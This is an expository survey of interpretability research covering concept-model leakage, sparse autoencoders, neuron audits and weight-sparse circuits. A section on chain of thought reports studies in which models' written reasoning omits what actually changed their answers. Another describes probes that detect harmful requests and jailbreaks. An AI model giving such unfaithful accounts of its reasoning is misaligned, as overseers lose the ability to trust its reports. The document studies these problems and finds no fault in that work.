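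Rounding removes the hidden bit, but it also removes the model's uncertainty, and a score near 0.5 can be a useful warning. Lockhart and colleagues recovered some of that uncertainty by running the concept network many times with different neurons randomly switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. A point far from the boundary rounds the same way every time, so the average doesn't show its exact distance. On the four clusters, accuracy stayed at chance. On a dataset where uncertainty about the concept was informative, accuracy rose from 52% with plain rounding to 95%. But rounding may not be enough to keep out hidden information, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the data, even when the concepts are random and mean nothing.

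### A spare unit for the missing concept

If a model leaks because its list of concepts is too short, an obvious response is to add unnamed units for whatever is missing. Steerling-8B's unknown channel does this on a large scale. Mahinpei and colleagues tried it on a small scale, with three independent yes-or-no concepts and the task of predicting whether at least two were true. They measured performance with AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

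A jointly trained model with units for only two of the three concepts scored 0.999, although the true labels for those two allow at most 0.875. The two units evidently also carried information about the third concept. When the researchers added a spare, unnamed unit, it didn't reliably pick up the third concept, and in some runs it carried information about the two named ones.

They also tested a method that forces units to be uncorrelated, and could still predict any of the concepts from any of the units. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, a number picked uniformly between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square. Guide Labs' independence loss also detects only linear relationships, so it could miss the same kind of overlap. Finding out whether it does in Steerling-8B would require testing the model itself.

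### Putting a number on leakage

In all these experiments, researchers knew in advance how well the concepts ought to predict the answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, wanted a measure that works on any model with concept labels. They use mutual information, I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The concepts-task leakage score for one concept is:

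CTL = (I(score, answer) − I(label, answer)) / H(answer)

H(answer) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The researchers set CTL to zero if it comes out negative. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, H is 1 bit. The label "black feathers" gives 0 bits about which bird it is, and the leaky unit's score gives 1, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It goes up if the scores for "red wing" and "hooked beak" give more information about each other than their labels do.

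A comparison by Parisini and colleagues shows why accuracy can't replace such measures. They trained two models on pictures of coloured shapes, identical except that the second gave a tenth as much weight to the concept loss. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, which should do no harm when the predictions are already right. The first model lost no accuracy, but the second did 67 percentage points worse than an answer-predicting stage trained directly on the true labels.

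Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was 0.72 for the bird photographs. For an older leakage score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Parisini and colleagues confirmed that putting more weight on the concept loss reduces leakage, but only to a certain level. At high weights, the models began to perform worse on the task.

CTL examines one unit at a time, so it can miss information that units carry only in combination. Suppose two units each carry a hidden bit, and the bird is a raven exactly when the bits differ. Neither unit reveals anything alone, so both get a CTL of zero, though together they determine whether the bird is a raven. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that would detect this. They train one classifier on the true concept labels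 and another on the labels plus all the model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain information that the labels lack. The method depends on how good the classifiers are, and a few of the estimates came out negative, which the real quantity cannot be. Most of the tests used artificial data.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows directly from how people train these models. The concept loss requires the "red wing" unit to contain enough information to predict red wings, but it doesn't penalise any other information in the unit. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy this requirement.

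To test how much extra information a model's units carry, researchers left some facts about each image out of the concept list and measured how much the units reduced uncertainty about those facts. In one dataset of object images, the withheld fact was the object's horizontal position, which was related to the task. An ordinary network's units removed 35% of the uncertainty, and a concept bottleneck's removed 28%. The units of concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers, removed 43%, more than the ordinary network's even though their concepts were named. In another dataset, the concept bottleneck's units removed 21% of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

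Their remedy adds the missing term as a penalty during training. A small extra component predicts each unit's value from the true concept label, and the penalty applies when the actual value differs from the prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent, so all photographs with black feathers should end up near the same value. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which would hide a difference as small as the one between the crow and the raven.

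With the strongest penalty, the units in the first set of pictures contained no information about the object's position, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The researchers had deliberately left out concepts that the task needed, so the original accuracy was possible only because the named units also contained the missing information. On the bird photographs, the same penalty cut accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, and some extra information remained. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

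### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, ICML, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from results like these. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will make avoidable mistakes. The paper defines leakage as "benign" when it meets two conditions. The model's units must preserve any information that helps with the answer but is missing from the listed concepts, and the information about each concept must sit in a part of the model that people can change without disturbing the rest.

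The crow and raven example fails the second condition, because correcting the feathers destroyed the hidden bit. A medical example from Parisini and colleagues fails in the same way. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the "grade" unit may come to encode some information about spread too. A doctor who corrects the grade would then overwrite that information, changing the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade. If a separate unit held the information about spread, correcting the grade would leave it intact.

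Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 named concepts. One model had a unit for each of those concepts plus 500 unnamed units. An extra training step set all the named units to their true values and penalised wrong species predictions. The comparison model was an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage.

| | Leaky model | Independent bottleneck |
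|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| AUC for the named concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Units available to the second stage | 522 | 22 |

The leaky model also responded well to corrections. To see whether the two models used concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the models had 4.31 of the five in common, hardly fewer than the 4.45 shared by two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the extra training step, the leaky model had only 2.01 in common with the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the bottleneck counts as interpretable, the leaky model should too.

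This argument is strong for corrections but weaker for explanations. The five largest weights can match even when 500 small ones add up to most of the result, and comparing only the top five wouldn't detect this. The leaky model's accuracy on species was about 26 percentage points higher, so on at least a quarter of the photographs it was right and the bottleneck was wrong, probably because of the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but replies that a pure bottleneck with the same short list can't give full ones either. That is true of explaining the bird's species, but a pure bottleneck does fully explain its own answer, even though that answer is often wrong.

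The paper also defends designs that are harder to read than this one. When 500 unnamed units hold the extra information, an inspector can see that it exists and measure its share of the output, as with Steerling-8B's residual. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga helped to invent, mix that information into each concept's own list of numbers, where an inspector can't easily separate it. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside, rather than refutes, the worry that leakage may make corrections unreliable on data unlike the training data.

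### When the units are words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. These steps are made of ordinary words, so their meaning appears to be clear already. Unlike the names in the bird classifier, the words can affect what the model writes next, because it takes its earlier words as input. But a sentence inside a model may not keep its ordinary meaning, which is also Bengio's worry about Scientist AI.

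This is hard to check in ordinary prose, so researchers have turned to puzzles where a program can verify each step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training text for each maze contained the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest total when the steps taken to reach it are added to the estimated steps from there to the goal. Each line recorded a square and these two numbers, so a program could replay the search and find any false step.

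The researchers then trained a second model on the same mazes, but paired each maze with the search record of a different one. They trained a third model on only the paths.

| Text before the path in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Correct paths with valid steps, same kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Steps for this maze | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
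| Steps for another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

The model trained on irrelevant steps wrote irrelevant steps and then usually gave the right path. Writing something first helped, since the model that wrote only paths did very badly, but the text didn't have to be about the maze. Some mixtures of the two kinds of training text worked worse than either kind alone, which led Valmeekam and colleagues to suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Extra words may also help because each one gives the network another round of computation before it answers.

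The content of the steps can still matter. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the same swap in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using invented school maths problems and models of 124 million parameters. Models trained on other problems' solutions answered nearly every problem that needed up to four operations. Their accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen, where a model trained on the right solutions scored 98.8%. Always answering zero would score about 15%. Perhaps a network of this size can solve a short problem internally, whatever it writes, but needs real intermediate results for a long one.

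Puduppully and colleagues also checked the model trained only on correct solutions. On problems like those in training, nearly all its correct answers came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations compared with at most 15 in training, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these solutions had correct grammar and arithmetic, and their only error was using the wrong quantities.

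One of their problems, about manatees in a salt marsh, shows how this can happen. All sums wrap around at 23, like a clock with 23 hours. There are 21 manatees, and each has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). To count the organs in one manatee, the model should add glands and ilea, which gives 39, or 16 after wrapping around. If it adds manatees and ilea instead, it also gets 16. The number is right and every later step can proceed as normal, but the sentence refers to the wrong quantities. This is a grounding error in Wentworth's sense, and the checking program catches it only because it compares names as well as values.

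In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the words in 10% of the sentences in the training solutions. None of the resulting model's solutions passed the check, but it did as well as the original, scoring 60.1% on the hardest problems against the original's 58.0%. When they shuffled 30% of the sentences, accuracy on those problems fell to 27.8%. Lightly scrambled text can evidently still be useful to the model, even if it fails a strict check. Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid solution doesn't prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the model.

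*Position* (2025), which argues against describing these intermediate words as thinking, reports a test on larger, existing models from the Llama and Qwen families. Researchers trained them further to answer questions, using either correct or incorrect intermediate steps, always followed by the correct answer. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. All three papers come at least partly from the same research group at Arizona State University, and the most exact results are for small models on artificial puzzles, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat them on current systems.

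There is reason to expect something similar in larger systems, though. A concept loss ties the word "red wing" to its unit, however loosely, but Puduppully and colleagues note that well-known recipes for training reasoning models, such as the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reward correct answers and proper formatting and not the content of the steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained one of their maze models this way, its share of correct paths rose from 41% to 64%, but the share of those correct paths that had valid steps fell from 89% to 52%.

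Even if every step of the written reasoning is valid, it may not give the real reason for the answer. To test that, a researcher has to change a possible cause and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then answers C when the researcher adds a note that a professor favours C. If the written reasoning for C discusses only chemistry, it omits what changed the answer, even if everything it says about chemistry is true. Puduppully and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which plausible written reasoning failed to mention factors that had influenced the answer. Such a test works only for causes the researcher thinks to add or remove, just as an auditor has to suspect that the "sports" unit responds to gender before rewriting the match report.

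## How much can be read off a network whose concepts were not named in advance?

In the chemistry example, the researcher already suspected that the professor's note had changed the answer. Someone inspecting the bird classifier with unnamed concepts has six numbers and no initial guess about what they represent. Researchers have different tools for checking whether those numbers contain a particular concept, listing the concepts that might be there, naming them, and finding out which ones produce the answer.

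### Looking for one concept with a probe

If the inspector already has a concept in mind, a probe is the cheapest tool. The inspector labels some photographs for red wings, runs them through the finished network and records the six middle numbers for each. A small classifier then learns how to weight those numbers, while the network itself stays unchanged. Suppose the probe arrives at this formula:

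score = 1.5 × fourth number − 0.5 × second number − 2

For the photograph in the earlier example, the fourth number is 2.44 and the second is −1.20, so the score is 3.66 + 0.60 − 2 = 2.26. The usual S-shaped function turns this into a 91% probability of a red wing.

If the probe also works on new photographs, the six numbers contain enough information to pick out red-winged birds, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. The second stage of the classifier may still not use that information, just as the earlier model did not use what the "sports" probe detected. The network may also lack a separate concept of red wings. If most of the red-winged birds in the photographs perch on reeds, a probe that responds to a mixture of reeds and black feathers could do nearly as well. Probing is also limited to concepts that someone thought to test for.

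### Listing concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes the network's internal values x, converts them into a longer list z of feature values, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

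loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b. Each feature has its own pattern in W_dec, and x̂ is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus an offset. The first part of the loss measures how badly x̂ matches x. The second part penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The charge is what pushes the autoencoder towards concepts. Take the two neurons from the first section, which represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart. One possible dictionary has a feature for each concept. Another has a feature for each neuron's positive values and one for its negative values. Both can rebuild all three photographs below exactly, so with λ at 0.1 only the charge differs:

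| The photograph shows | Values of the two neurons | Loss with one feature per concept | Loss with features for single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hooked beak | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Webbed feet | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Training therefore favours the dictionary of concepts. But it also favours any other compact description of the data. If red wings and hooked beaks always appeared together, the neurons would hold (0.5, 0.87) every time. A single feature with that pattern would add 0.1 to the loss and two separate features would add 0.2, so the autoencoder would merge the two concepts, even if later layers treated them differently. Wolff's compression program would have stored "sredwing" for the same reason.

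Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs at one point in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In this model it has 2,304 numbers per token, which the autoencoder rewrote using 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

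### Naming features automatically

A feature starts out as an index number and a collection of passages that activate it. Nobody can read 73,728 such collections, so researchers have language models name the features. In the procedure Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy of the model then gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and guesses which half. The feature's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

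A high score shows that the description separates passages that activate the feature from random text, which is a fairly easy test. Suppose a feature responds only to red wings and the model describes it as "birds". Every activating passage mentions a bird and hardly any random passage does, so the score is near 1, although the description is much too broad. Fifty passages about yellow wings would reveal the mistake, because they fit the description but don't activate the feature.

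Averages over randomly chosen features can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, point out that such an average gives a tidy feature that is almost never active the same weight as a messy one that is active all the time. Even a perfect description of when a feature activates does not explain what the feature does to the output.

### Tracing a circuit by intervention

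To find that out, the inspector has to change something. One common method is activation patching, which uses two inputs that differ in one respect. Suppose the bird classifier's fourth number is 2.44 for the photograph of the blackbird and 0.20 for an edited copy in which the wing is black. The inspector runs the original photograph, replaces 2.44 with 0.20 and lets the network finish. If the probability of blackbird drops from 96% to 45%, the fourth number carries much of the red wing's effect on the answer. The inspector can repeat this on other units and connections to find a circuit, the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour.

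The inspector can then test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour by freezing every unit outside it at its average value and checking whether the behaviour stays intact. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the inspector freezes the units inside it and checks whether the behaviour is ruined. A circuit that passes both tests may still work differently on other kinds of input, and people may have described its units wrongly.

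In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that needed thousands of autoencoder features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. They credit Anthropic's circuit tracing with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. But they add that the method doesn't fully explain attention, the step in which a model selects which earlier tokens to draw on, and that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit. They also object more broadly that such circuits may partly reflect the features researchers chose to build them from.

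### Do trained features beat random ones?

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so it's hard to say how many of them an autoencoder has found. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data for which they knew the list. They generated 3,200 random patterns of 100 numbers each, added up about 20 of them at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the sums.

When some patterns were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, the autoencoders reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four types found only 7–9% of the patterns, nearly all common, while the fourth found 43%. When all the patterns were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9% of them and the others found almost none. One of those three still reconstructed about two-thirds of the variation, despite finding only 3 of the 3,200 patterns. Good reconstruction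 is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, especially the rare ones.

On the real language model, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. In the restricted version that did best, each feature's pattern had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means two patterns point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated).

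| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Patterns kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test takes a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

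The handicap is mild, so these results are less bad for autoencoders than they sound. A pattern with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a concept it has learned. Two random patterns of 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Completely fixed random patterns did worse on most tests. They explained 58% of the variation, and their editing score was roughly 0.6. In another version, the researchers fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and only about 30% of the features got a description score above 0.7.

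Fixed random patterns matched the ordinary autoencoder at detecting concepts in one setting, where both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, one will often fit a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders, meaning that a new autoencoder should have to beat these baselines before anyone believes its features.

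agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders and automatic naming seemed to work about as well on untrained language models as on trained ones. agarriga blames the naming more than the autoencoders. That's plausible, since a description like "birds" could pass the usual test for many features that merely respond to particular words.

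### A different seed, a different dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared under a different seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

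The other 70% may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's internal values and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones added little and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

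Unstable features also occupied much the same region of the model's internal space in each run. Different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as a flat field can be mapped using north and east or north-east and north-west. If a dictionary's choice of directions is this arbitrary, its feature names describe only one training run, and an auditor who repeats the work with a new seed will have to name the features again.

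### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were revealing a model's concepts, they should help with some practical job. In March 2025, they reported a test on Gemma 2 9B of whether autoencoders could help detect that a user wanted to do harm. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds, including new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. Some test prompts only looked harmful, for example because they asked for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request.

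An ordinary linear probe, which can use all the model's internal values at that layer, was almost perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original values also did worse on new prompts, so the autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmful intent.

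The features did help with debugging. They exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as brackets at the end, which a detector could have used as a shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods.

DeepMind's team lowered the priority of autoencoder research. It kept the method as one tool among others and suggested that the field had put too much work into it. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse engineering to directly useful problems.

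It isn't clear what the result implies about concepts. Smith and colleagues note that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the probe may combine many smaller ones. In that case, the autoencoder could be working properly and still do worse than the probe. An inspector who wants to know whether a request is harmful should still use a probe. An autoencoder makes more sense when the inspector doesn't yet know what to look for.

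### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence for it, including a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

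Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't start mixing unrelated things.

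Many neurons in language models that seem to mix concepts may have developed step by step. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers are unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with two unrelated functions can count as two poles with one function each. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

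In the autoencoder example's two-neuron layer, the first neuron is positive for red wings and negative for both hooked beaks and webbed feet. The second is positive for hooked beaks and negative for webbed feet. Three of the four poles have a single job, even though the layer is a clear example of superposition. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job.

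*Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

### Testing neurons in larger models

In November 2026, Goodfire published measurements to go with the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than their others.

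AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. First, another model used them to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would be active in a passage. As with autoencoder features, this test compared the passages with random text, so a description that is too broad could still do well. The second, harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model guessed from the description. These guesses repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. Finally, models used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

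The second test is the best evidence, because a vague description wouldn't supply the right value for each token. The test covers only strong activations. The team argues that these have most of the effect on the output, but acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

One model can't show what happens as models grow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by pseudonymous authors, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, though, so the number it needed rose:

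| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if all of those 286,000 neurons had perfect descriptions, a person would need 33 days, at ten seconds per neuron, to read what went into a single token. As with the hospital's decision tree, a person could understand each neuron without being able to follow the whole computation. According to the reply, Goodfire also left one always-active subnetwork untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the same model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

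Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

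Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So training on labels still works better when the inspector knows what to look for, as it did at DeepMind.

The optimists and the sceptics are partly studying different parts of the network. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on the residual stream, while Goodfire studied neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions because it needs to, but that the MLP neurons do not, because interference would cause too much noise. If that's right, both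 neurons and autoencoders are useful. But the evidence for readable neurons is only weeks old and comes from open models, and nobody has published a similar audit of a closed frontier model.

### Codes instead of graded values

Another approach is to train a network to have a simpler internal structure without specifying its concepts in advance. The units still need names afterwards, but they should be easier to interpret.

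Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman's codebook features were an early attempt that used a fixed list of on-or-off codes. Each code is a pattern of numbers. The program compares the network's values with every code and passes on the sum of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity. Further training adjusts the codes and the network together so that the network can still perform its task.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle with a known answer. An invented machine moved between 100 numbered states, each with ten possible next states, and a small transformer learned to predict the next digit from records such as 18-00-39. Each layer had 128 neurons, far fewer than the 686 combinations of a state and a digit that the model had to track. The researchers found separate codes for states and for these combinations. For example, code 2543 in one layer was active for the 0 in state 40. On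 average, when a state's code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons.

Swapping the codes for one state with those for another made the network predict as if it were in the second state, so it was using the codes as their names suggested. The version analysed allowed only one code at each point and made valid moves 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original network. Allowing 128 codes at each point raised this to 96%, but an inspector would have many more codes to read.

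### How a sparse network closes a quotation

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A network with so few connections per neuron can't easily spread a concept across many units.

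To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a probability of roughly 86% when the rest of the network was frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first of its two steps, an early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, so the researchers call it a "quote detector". The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

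Then an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the detector to decide where to look and the classifier to decide what to copy. Suppose the model has read `print('hello world` and must choose the next token. With invented values, the head multiplies the detector by 6 to get an attention score, and converts the scores to shares in the way the bird classifier converts logits to probabilities:

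| Token | Quote detector | Attention score | Share of attention | Quote type | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| `('` | 1 | 6 | 99.3% | −1 | −0.99 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

The total is −0.99, and a negative total makes the single quotation mark more likely. If the string had opened with a double mark, the quote type would have been 1 and the total 0.99, making a double mark more likely.

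This is about as complete an explanation as anyone has given for something a trained language model does. The model could still do its tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits, and did badly when they froze the circuits. But string closing uses only nine of the 41 connections between its circuit's four main parts and the rest of the network. Some but not all of the circuit's units have a single meaning across all the training data. The researchers interpreted only three circuits, which they picked because they looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day.

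Another of the three circuits determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two. The researchers describe one of its units as encoding "list depth", but the unit averages over all the tokens so far, so its value is closer to the share of tokens that are opening brackets. Two opening brackets give 0.25 among 8 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The circuit led the researchers to predict that the model would close only one bracket in a long enough nested list, which the name "list depth" would not have suggested. The prediction was correct, and long nested lists also caused this error in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

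*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have individual explanations, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried using them to interpret an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of one model into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These early results show that the two models share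 a usable signal, but they don't show that the models have the same circuit.

### Turning found features into a named bottleneck

The post-hoc tools can also supply the concept list for a model that is transparent by construction. *Discover-then-Name* did this by putting a classifier directly on top of an autoencoder's features. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) add a step in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, because they regard a feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does.

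The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on a finished image network. GPT-4.1 is shown ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and proposes a name for the feature. It then labels about 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25, for whether the named concept is present. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a simple classifier learns to predict the answer from the concept scores. The features are named after the first network is trained but before the concept layer is, so the names help determine what the new units learn. If GPT-4.1 calls a red-wing feature "birds", the new unit will learn to detect birds.

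On bird photographs, the method produced 278 concepts and identified 73.7% of the species correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. The researchers tuned the classifier so that about five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contribution to each species' score. Other concept bottlenecks with the same limit scored between 38% and 69%.

They also replaced the concepts with random words to check whether the names mattered. With three to five contributing concepts, the real ones gave better accuracy. With ten or more, random words did about as well, because the scores leaked enough other information to identify the bird. A long explanation from such a model may therefore be less trustworthy than a short one.

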